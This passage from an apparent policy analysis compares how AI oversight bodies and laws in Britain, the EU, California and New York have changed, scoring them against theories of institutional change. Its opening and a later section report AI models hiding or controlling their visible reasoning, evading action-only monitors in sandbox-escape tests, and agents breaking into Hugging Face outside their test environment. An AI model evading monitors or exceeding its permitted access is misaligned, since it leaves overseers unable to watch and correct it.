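Its December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, is even further from ordinary security work. Developers can currently catch some bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing any reasoning, and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In another test, researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed environments for running software). Recent models evaded a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did. The institute concluded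 that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

Both studies fall under the part of the 2023 plan on deception and loss of control. So does a letter to the prime minister that the institute's directors published on 30 November (de Zoete and Burnikell 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). In a passage that Burnham read to a Commons committee, the directors wrote that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed their uncertainty (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). They also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times (2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

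The studies the institute published in late 2026 fit its old name, the AI Safety Institute, at least as well as its new one. Publications are an imperfect guide to what staff do, and much of the institute's work for the security services is presumably secret, but there is little sign of erosion except in its work on bias.

### Money and people

The institute's resources have grown since its early days, when it had dozens of researchers and £100 million. By October 2026, Narayan counted more than a hundred technical experts there, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards.

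The same package created new bodies alongside the institute. A £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to detect biological threats, with up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models. The lab is a mild case of layering, since it has a different job from the institute, which received new money at the same time. The two could still compete for biologists who understand AI. The credits also make the government more reliant on companies whose models the institute tests.

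Senior staff have moved closer to ministers. In September the government made Jade Leung vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the prime minister's new AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office 2026, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*). This resembles the American plan to bring the center's officials into the White House and carries the same risk to independence, though the British institute has so far kept publishing.

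### Why the American outcome was different

Mahoney and Thelen's table predicted the kind of change reasonably well. Kyle gave an existing body a new emphasis without amending the 2023 paper, which is closer to strict conversion than Lutnick's replacement of the American mission. Hacker's prediction is harder to reject than it looks, because a minister's announcement at an international conference could count as open revision. Neither table explains why conversion led the British institute to lose one subject and the US center to lose most of its public voice.

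Ministers' support best explains the institute's survival. A Conservative government created it, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. The US center went through a similar handover, but the UK institute's new government was supportive. Burnham credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with founding "a global asset". My scoring table gave ministers' support one point, which is probably too little for the factor that seems to have mattered most.

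The British institute's larger budget is mostly a result of that support, but it also matters in itself because it pays for staff whose findings ministers and companies want to hear. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with attracting top technical talent despite paying less than industry. Expertise alone offers less protection. The US center also has respected researchers and agreements with leading developers, but officials still halted its public reports.

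The British and American institutes both depended on the executive, so neither country's legislature decided what happened to them. The parliamentary system therefore explains little, even though it should have left the British institute more exposed, because a prime minister with a Commons majority faces fewer vetoes than an American president.

Britain's position in the industry may matter more. Most frontier developers are foreign, so good testing is one of the few ways Britain can influence them. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) offers the institute's expertise to other countries and puts AI safety at the top of Britain's plans for chairing the G20 in 2027. Ministers who want to lead on AI safety have good reason to let the institute publish its warnings. They would have less reason to let it publish criticism of the government's own use of AI, and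 such a publication would be a better test of the institute's independence.

Drift is now a bigger danger to the institute than further conversion. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its access to models before release has come under threat, and it has no legal power to demand that access. Reynolds's refusal to make testing compulsory looks like drift as Hacker, Pierson and Thelen define it, since the government is knowingly leaving the rules alone while the technology changes. Mahoney and Thelen's table associates drift with strong veto power, but no veto in Parliament is stopping this government from acting. Reynolds says the obstacle is that foreign developers could keep their technology out of Britain. If one of them stopped sharing its models before release, the institute could test them only after release, along with everyone else.

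## European Union: the AI Office and the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company that refuses to let it examine a general-purpose AI model, whereas Britain has to rely on developers' goodwill. The Commission exercises this power through its AI Office. It can change or close the Office alone, but amending the Act also requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states vote.

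The Act changed first, although by that reasoning the Office should have been the easier target. In July 2026, less than two years after the Act entered into force, the three institutions amended it with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus postponed some of the Act's main duties and gave the Office more power.

### Scoring the Office and the Act

The table applies the three questions about veto power as things stood on 1 August 2024, when the Act entered into force.

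| Question | AI Office | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose consent is needed to end it? | 0: the Commission's alone | 2: the Commission's, Parliament's and the Council's |
| Who controls money and appointments? | 0: the Commission department that houses it | 1: the Commission and national governments, each for its own enforcers |
| Do veto holders defend it? | 1: the Commission had just created it, but also wanted to promote AI | 2: Parliament and the Council had just passed it |

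The Office scores 1 out of 6 and the Act scores 5. Four or more governments that together represent more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can also block an amendment in the Council.

For discretion, the Office scores 7 out of 8, the same as the American, British and South Korean institutes. The European Commission's founding decision lists the Office's tasks but doesn't specify how much of each it must do. These tasks include investigating possible infringements and developing ways to test models, but also supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contributing to Europe's competitiveness. Britain, by contrast, left the promotion of AI with a government department when it founded its institute. To shift from policing AI to promoting it, the Office would only need to move officials from one listed task to another. The decision makes this fairly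 easy, because the Office draws its staff from people already in its Commission department or redeployed within it.

Weak veto power and high discretion point to conversion in Mahoney and Thelen's table. But the Commission could not escape the Act by closing the Office. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, confirms that the Commission has exclusive authority over general-purpose models. If the Office closed, another department would have to use those powers.

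### Five provisions, two predictions

Interpretive discretion varies too much across the Act for a single score, so the table below rates five provisions separately. The strong veto power that protects the Act as a whole applies to all five.

| Provision | Wording that matters | Discretion | Mahoney and Thelen predict | Hacker predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates on which duties begin | Days in the calendar | Low | Layering | Drift |
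| Presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Low | Layering | Drift |
| Definition of systemic risk | Large-scale harm from the "most advanced" models | High | Drift | Conversion |
| Code of practice | Voluntary for companies; the Commission judges whether it is adequate | High | Drift | Conversion |
| Evaluation of models | The Office "may" conduct it | High | Drift | Conversion |

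Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not justify it (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

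Systemic risk has a much looser definition. A European Commission Q&A page describes it as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. The code of practice, first published in summer 2025, turns such phrases into steps companies can take. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code or in another way.

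Article 92 of the AI Act allows but does not require the AI Office to evaluate a model when the provider's documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code.

For this last provision, Hacker's view of what vetoes can block seems more plausible than Mahoney and Thelen's. Parliament can criticise the Commission for not investigating, but it cannot use its vote on legislation to make an official open a case.

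### How the Omnibus became law

The Commission published its proposal to amend the AI Act on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). An explanatory text in the records of the Council of the EU commits the Commission to a "clear, simple, and innovation-friendly implementation" of the Act. Most of the Act had yet to apply, so the Commission was asking to revise a law it had itself proposed before companies had tried to comply with it in full.

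Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees handled the proposal jointly, and Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March 2026. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that Parliament wanted stricter conditions for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, in line with the EU's data protection authorities. The final law allows such use only when "strictly necessary".

Governments also tried to make additions, such as Spain's proposal for a new entry on the Act's list of banned AI practices. In comments to the Council of the EU, Belgium supported the aim but wrote that it should not delay the planned progress of the Omnibus. This is slight evidence about one country, but it suggests that Belgium cared about finishing the revision in time.

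Negotiators had expected to agree in late April. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over Annex I, the Act's list of existing product-safety laws. By 13 May the Council had promised in a letter to approve the negotiated text. European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament adopted it on 16 June. The Council followed on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties it postponed would have begun to apply. The process took about eight months and needed only one reading in Parliament.

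### What the amendments changed

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of the rules on high-risk AI the most consequential change. Most high-risk systems are applications, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight.

| Change | Provision | Kind of change |
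|---|---|---|
| Delayed | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems: from August 2026 to December 2027 | Displacement |
| Delayed | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products: from August 2027 to August 2028 | Displacement |
| Delayed | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale: from August to December 2026 | Displacement |
| Weakened | Duty to ensure that staff understand AI: now a duty to support their learning, with no required level | Displacement |
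| Narrowed | Definition of a "safety component"; machinery moves to its own safety law | Displacement |
| Added | Bans on AI systems for making sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, from December 2026 | Layering |
| Moved to the AI Office | Supervision of many AI systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, or built into very large platforms and search engines | Mostly layering |

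The delay can have lasting effects because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption existed before the delay, but it now also covers products released during the extra sixteen months. A company could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without meeting the requirements.

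Some of the changes that look like cuts may not reduce protection. Machinery leaves the main regime for high-risk AI, but the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify where other product laws already offer enough protection, so that companies need not meet the same requirement twice. The text forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection. Whether the replacements are equivalent will depend on rules the Commission has yet to write.

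The Office gained most from the amendments. The Act had already given it a role where one company developed both the model and the system built on it. The Omnibus extended this role to companies in the same corporate group and made the Office the only supervisor of these systems, with exceptions for areas such as policing, courts and finance. Its officials may now enter business premises, copy records and order companies to provide access to their AI systems. They can also make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties until it complies. If a national authority asks the Office to look into a suspected violation, the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

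This has probably strengthened the Office's position too. The Act now assigns it so many named duties that abolishing it would cause a good deal of legal trouble, although the Commission could still move it to another department or change its staff.

The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change the main rules for developers of frontier models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every addition and deletion, shows no change to Article 51. The duties of providers whose models carry systemic risk and the Commission's power to fine them also remain the same.

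In this area, the Omnibus changed only the rules on the code of practice. It removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts under the supervision of member states, and requires the Commission to publish its judgement of whether the code is adequate. According to the preamble, formal approval was unnecessary because the codes have limited legal effect. Companies can still rely on a code that the Commission considers adequate, so the loss looks minor, but the Commission has one fewer way to give a voluntary document more force.

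### Why the vetoes did not stop the delay

Mahoney and Thelen's table predicted layering for the start dates, and Hacker's predicted drift. Both were wrong, because the three institutions replaced the dates. The new bans and the Office's wider role fit Mahoney and Thelen's prediction of layering for a well-protected law, but the same act also replaced the dates, which strong vetoes should have made unlikely.

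Tsebelis's account of veto players helps explain why requiring three institutions to agree did little to prevent a delay to the high-risk rules. All three accepted that the rules could not start on time. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, the technical standards for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies.

The governments in the Council had partly created the problem themselves. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, cites a briefing by the European Parliament's think tank showing that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point for AI supervision. The deadline had been 2 August 2025. This neglect led to displacement when the same governments voted to postpone the rules, partly because national supervision was not ready.

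A veto was also harder to use here than usual. Blocking a proposal normally leaves things as they are, but the Act set its own timetable, so blocking the Omnibus would have brought the duties into force on 2 August without the accompanying standards. Even sincere supporters of the Act might have feared that this would discredit it. Opponents of a delay could have demanded a shorter one, but the approaching date pressured everyone to accept some delay.

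The precision of the dates made open revision more likely. If the Act had required companies to comply "once standards are available", the Commission could have waited without anyone's approval. Because the Act set a specific date, the only lawful way to delay was to amend it. This supports Mahoney and Thelen's claim that precise rules prevent quiet reinterpretation, but not their view of what happens next when the rules' defenders hold vetoes.

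Parliament and the governments left the frontier rules intact, added bans and gave the enforcer new powers. They seem to have defended the Act as a whole but given up its timetable, so the third question in the scoring table should apply to each provision separately. By November 2025, an analyst could have lowered the score for the high-risk dates from 2 to 0 or 1 without knowing the outcome, because the Commission had proposed the delay and many governments had missed their own deadlines.

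A less generous reading is that industry had complained about the cost of the Act, and missing standards gave the institutions a respectable reason for relief that some of them wanted anyway. The weakening of the AI literacy duty supports this reading, because that duty did not depend on a technical standard and the preamble justifies the change mainly by the burden on smaller companies. On the other hand, anyone using the Omnibus to weaken the Act generally had an obvious opportunity to postpone the frontier rules too, and the final law did not postpone them. Another postponement in late 2027, after standards had arrived, would be much harder to explain as a practical necessity.

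### Drift in the 10²⁵ threshold

Legislators use the number of training operations as a rough measure of how capable a model will be. It is easy to count and available before anyone has tested the model, but it goes out of date as developers get the same performance from less computing.

If such gains cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three every year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations at the start would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. A developer could then train an equally capable model with roughly a ninth of the computing that triggers the presumption.

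The threefold rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Fivefold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²² |

At the threefold rate, the required computing falls to a tenth of the threshold in about 25 months. By December 2026, 28 months after the Act entered into force, a model would need about 7.7 × 10²³ operations to match one that needed 10²⁵ at the start. The computing thresholds in California's and New York's laws have the same problem.

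Whether the calculation supports a lower threshold depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to catch any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, the number should fall as efficiency improves, because models trained with less computing will gain that ability. The Act, however, ties systemic risk to the most advanced models of the day. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Commission may update the number so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". At the time, only a handful of companies made such models, and training one at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. As developers spend more on computing, more models that are far from the frontier will pass 10²⁵, which would be a reason to raise the number.

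Over time, the compute threshold can therefore miss models trained with little compute that have capabilities that were alarming two years earlier, and catch models trained with a lot of compute that are now ordinary. No single number can correct both errors, so the Commission would have to combine the threshold with tests of what models can do, which Article 51 allows.

The legislators anticipated that the threshold might need updating. Article 51 states that the Commission "shall" amend it "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. "Shall" creates a duty, but "when necessary" leaves the Commission to judge when that duty applies.

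To change the threshold, the Commission adopts a delegated act, a measure that fills in or updates details of a law. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. Under the EU treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. A group of governments large enough to block an amendment to the Act may therefore be too small to block a new threshold. Parliament or the Council can also withdraw the delegated power, which comes up for renewal every five years, first in summer 2029.

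By Hacker, Pierson and Thelen's conditions, this design makes drift less likely, because it encourages updates and makes them relatively hard to block. If the number does go out of date, it will most likely be because the Commission has not proposed a change.

The threshold in the official text of Article 51 was still 10²⁵ operations on 27 July 2026, unchanged since 2024. This may be the beginning of drift in the looser sense, but there is no sign that anyone is deliberately keeping the rule unchanged. The institutions left Article 51 alone when they reopened the Act, possibly because the Commission could change the number without them.

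The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. A dangerous model trained with little compute therefore escapes classification only if its provider does not report its capabilities and the Commission fails to notice or chooses not to act. Covering the gaps in the fixed threshold thus depends on a discretionary power and on people with enough expertise to use it. It would be good evidence of harmful drift if independent tests found a model below 10²⁵ dangerous and the Commission left it unclassified for months.

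### The first months of enforcement

The duties of general-purpose model providers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, examine models, order changes and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. For a large developer, 3 per cent could be far more than €15 million.

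Pressure on the Office had already increased in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高. Benifei is a defender who kept paying attention after the law passed, but he could not order an investigation himself.

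The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they went to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler's firm represents such providers, so he has a commercial interest in telling them to take enforcement seriously, but he also saw how the Office dealt with providers before and after August. He describes the earlier approach as very cooperative. In the new requests, the Office assumed that companies had already checked which rules applied to them and prepared their documents.

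Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's rules for AI systems, companies need not answer a simple request but may be fined for a misleading answer. If the term means the same here, the Office started with the mildest tool available. Even so, it acted within three weeks of gaining its powers, during the Brussels summer break. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing.

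The Commission took a harder tone in public on 11 September, when a journalist asked its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. He replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall over specific incidents. The Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

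Mahoney and Thelen's table predicted drift for the choice to investigate, and Hacker's predicted conversion. Neither had clearly happened by December 2026. The Office had begun to use its discretion to enforce the Act, and there was no sign that it had turned its investigative powers to another purpose. Four months is too short a period to conclude much more. Public threats are easy for the Commission to make, and information requests are routine for a regulator. An Article 92 evaluation in which outside experts examined a leading model over its developer's objections would be far stronger evidence that the Office intends to use its powers.

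### More powers, few evaluators

The Office's weakest point is probably its staffing. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when enforcement began. The Office has other staff, but this unit is the part most comparable to the British institute, which had more than a hundred technical experts. The unit has to follow the work of several of the world's richest companies and judge whether their answers are credible.

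The Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision to many of the products, such as chatbots and coding assistants, that companies build on their own models. The Office can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules on these products, but fines go to the EU's general budget. This layering of new duties on old ones could erode the Office's capacity for frontier safety work if complaints about everyday products took up its evaluators' time, even though each new power added to its formal authority.

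Legislators saw the risk and added a sentence to the Act saying that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources" to enforce it. The preamble also calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But the same sentence leaves the EU's budgetary procedure unaffected, so it does not entitle the Office to a fixed sum or number of posts. Parliament and the Council will have to provide the money in the EU's yearly budgets and in its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. The Commission will then decide how many of the new officials test models and how many promote European AI.

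## California and New York: state laws exposed to federal preemption

National governments voted on the changes when the EU revised its AI Act, but American state governments have no such vote in Congress. A valid federal law overrides any conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. This power, called *preemption*, is the main threat to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which are otherwise much better protected than the American or British institute.

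### What the two laws require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026. As reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, it covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year have the heaviest duties.

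These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

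Three state offices administer the law. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The office also receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Starting by January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the thresholds, but only the legislature can change them.

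New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended version, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of California's wording, including both thresholds and the definition of catastrophic risk, but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Large developers pay the office's costs, and it can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. It can recommend new thresholds in its yearly reports, which begin in 2028, but the act gives it no express power to set them.

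Neither state's officials have to test any models. Both laws depend on what companies disclose.

### Scores against repeal at home

The table scores both laws against an attempt by the state itself to repeal or weaken them.

| Question | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Whose consent is needed to end it? | 2: both chambers' and the governor's, or a large majority to override a veto | 2: the same |
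| Who controls money and appointments? | 1: the governor and legislature, but voters elect the attorney general | 2: developers fund the office, and voters elect the attorney general |
| Do veto holders defend it? | 2: the governor and legislature had just enacted it | 1: the governor had insisted on a weaker version |
| Does the text impose duties? | 0: developers must publish and report | 1: yes, but the office may add to them |
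| Are there numerical triggers? | 0: yes, and only the legislature can change them | 0: the same |
| Are the key terms narrow? | 1: a closed list of dangers, but "material" risk is arguable | 1: the same |
| Are there deadlines? | 0: 15 days for incidents | 0: 72 hours |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both score 5 out of 6 for veto power. SB 53 scores 1 out of 8 for discretion and the RAISE Act scores 2, far below the 7 that every AI institute received. Mahoney and Thelen's table predicts layering for both laws, while Hacker's predicts drift. These scores were not blind either.

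The low discretion scores apply only to officials, and companies have plenty of discretion. Each large developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. It can loosen the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. California also lets a developer choose its own "reasonable" schedule for reporting internal risks, whereas New York's office must agree to the schedule. If several companies weakened their frameworks in turn, the laws would protect the public less, even if officials interpreted them the same way as before.

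### New York's bill before and after the amendment

New York legislators passed a considerably stronger bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after legislative leaders agreed to change it, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The table compares the amendment with the bill as passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

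| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if it creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban |
| Safeguards | Developers must have "appropriate safeguards" | Developers must follow their own framework |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50, or over $1 billion |
| Smaller models copied from large ones | Covered if the computing cost more than $5 million | No separate rule |
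| Stolen model weights | Reportable if the theft shows an increased risk | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | The attorney general can seek them | Not among the listed remedies |
| Dedicated office | None | A new office that developers pay for |

The most important loss is the ban on releasing dangerous models. The passed bill would have let the attorney general ask a judge to stop a release. The attorney general can now seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework, but a company doesn't break its framework by making a risky release that the framework permits.

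The narrower definition of an incident also matters, and California uses the same one. If a model escapes its developer's control but injures nobody, the developer generally has to report the escape only if the model deceived the developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 may not qualify.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The June 2025 text contains neither, so legislators had dropped them before the negotiations with Hochul.

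The amendment repealed the article and replaced it with a new one, which is displacement. Under Mahoney and Thelen's table, a well-protected state law should change by layering, but the scores behind that prediction apply only once a law exists. Before Hochul signed, the status quo was no law, and her veto power protected that status quo. She could threaten a veto to demand a weaker text, and the bill's supporters had to accept her terms or risk losing the bill.

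Whether this was erosion depends on the baseline. Legislators weakened the rules before companies had to comply with them, though the stronger text may technically have applied for about a week, because the signed bill was originally due to take effect after ninety days, around 19 March. But erosion here means a body's loss of capacity, and on balance the amendment left New York with a better-equipped enforcer, because it created the main body, with its own income and the power to write rules. The attorney general did lose capacity on paper, because the bill as passed offered court orders, larger penalties and access to almost unredacted safety plans.

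### No veto in Congress

Newsom and California's legislators can refuse to repeal SB 53, but Congress can override it without their consent. SB 53 contains a clause that makes it inapplicable wherever federal law preempts it, though the clause probably changes little, since federal law would prevail anyway. Another clause overrides rules on the same subject that California's cities and counties have adopted since January 2025, much as a federal law might override SB 53.

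If veto power means only vetoes that state officials hold, both laws fall into the weakest veto category when the threat comes from Congress. Their wording is as precise as before, so discretion stays low. For this combination, Mahoney and Thelen's table predicts displacement, and Hacker's predicts layering.

Congress has many veto points, and most bills need sixty of a hundred votes to end debate in the Senate. Members who support the state laws can use these hurdles to block federal preemption. They can also agree to preemption in exchange for something else, and the governors of California and New York cannot stop them.

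The first serious attempt at federal preemption failed. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) describes a clause in a 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI models for ten years. Budget bills of this kind need only a simple majority in the Senate, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause on 1 July 2025, according to the Center for American Progress. Given that margin, some of the senators who voted to remove it must have favoured preemption in some other form. By November, House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill.

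### The executive order and the lawsuits

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had ninety days to list "onerous" laws, and states with laws on the list would lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked two regulators to look for grounds to override state rules, and the president's advisers to draft legislation.

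A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so each of these steps depended on a court, an agency's existing powers or money. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that the Commerce Department missed the deadline for its list. The delay also held up the Federal Communications Commission, which was to consider a national disclosure standard only after the list appeared. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission invited comments on a statement that federal law can implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act.

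Threats have worked better than legal arguments against state AI laws. MultiState found that Virginia's legislators held back on AI bills partly because the state might lose broadband money. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems. The governor signed a weaker replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had amended the act before, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. Still, a state's veto over repeal does little to protect a law if its own legislators decide it is no longer worth defending.

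California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are harder to preempt. The Federal Trade Commission's theory grew out of complaints that states force AI models to alter truthful answers, and neither act regulates a model's answers. The order also asked the Commerce Department to look for laws that compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment's free speech protections. That complaint fits the two acts better because disclosure is central to both, but no court had accepted the argument against either by the end of November 2026.

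### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

The more dangerous challenge came from Congress. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*; Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. The 269-page draft also had provisions on the US center.

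DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override all three state laws on frontier developers, including the one in Illinois. Mollenkamp reported in CQ Roll Call that the three-year preemption had already brought Trahan significant pushback. The research group LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. It also noted that Obernolte had moved far from his earlier support for the 2025 moratorium, which would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing".

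Trahan had also moved, from supporting stronger oversight to accepting preemption in exchange for it. Her change shows why vetoes in Congress don't reliably protect a state law. She had no reason to defend SB 53 if she could get similar duties nationwide.

In July the two sponsors turned part of the draft into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the bill's targets. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. It would leave in place general laws, rules for companies that only use AI, and laws protecting minors. The summary gives no end date for the preemption.

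The word "new" could mean only duties that a state adds after the federal law passes, which would spare SB 53, or any duty beyond the federal ones. The sponsors clearly intended the wider meaning, but a judge would have to decide.

The bill's sponsors want uniform rules "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", as Representative Scott Peters put it (quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). That argument is currently weaker for frontier developers than for other AI companies because New York copied so much of California's law. But these developers still face two reporting deadlines and two sets of officials, and other states may copy less closely.

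By December 2026 Congress had passed none of this. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee, and the bill will expire with the current Congress in early January. Democrats will then control the House. On 19 November Trahan published a plan for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws in force where they protect people more than the federal law does. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), so the president may be reluctant to sign a bill that adds federal duties and keeps the state ones.

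### Layering or displacement

Preemption fits awkwardly into Mahoney and Thelen's categories. It resembles layering in that Congress would add federal rules above SB 53 without repealing it. If Congress later repealed its own act, SB 53 would apply again without another vote in California. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably stay in force throughout, because they fall outside the three areas that the FRONTIER Act would preempt.

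Preemption can be classed as displacement because the overlapping state rules would no longer have any effect. When European conservatives added private pensions alongside public ones, the public schemes went on paying pensioners. After preemption, however, a developer could ignore the overlapping parts of SB 53 and obey only the federal law. Since nobody could enforce those parts, the practical result for developers and the public would be the same as if they had been repealed.

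The kind of preemption determines whether California's attorney general could still sue to enforce a given duty in SB 53 once the federal law took effect.

| Proposal | State duties on frontier developers | Federal duties | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 2025 | Unenforceable for ten years | Almost none | Displacement, close to plain removal |
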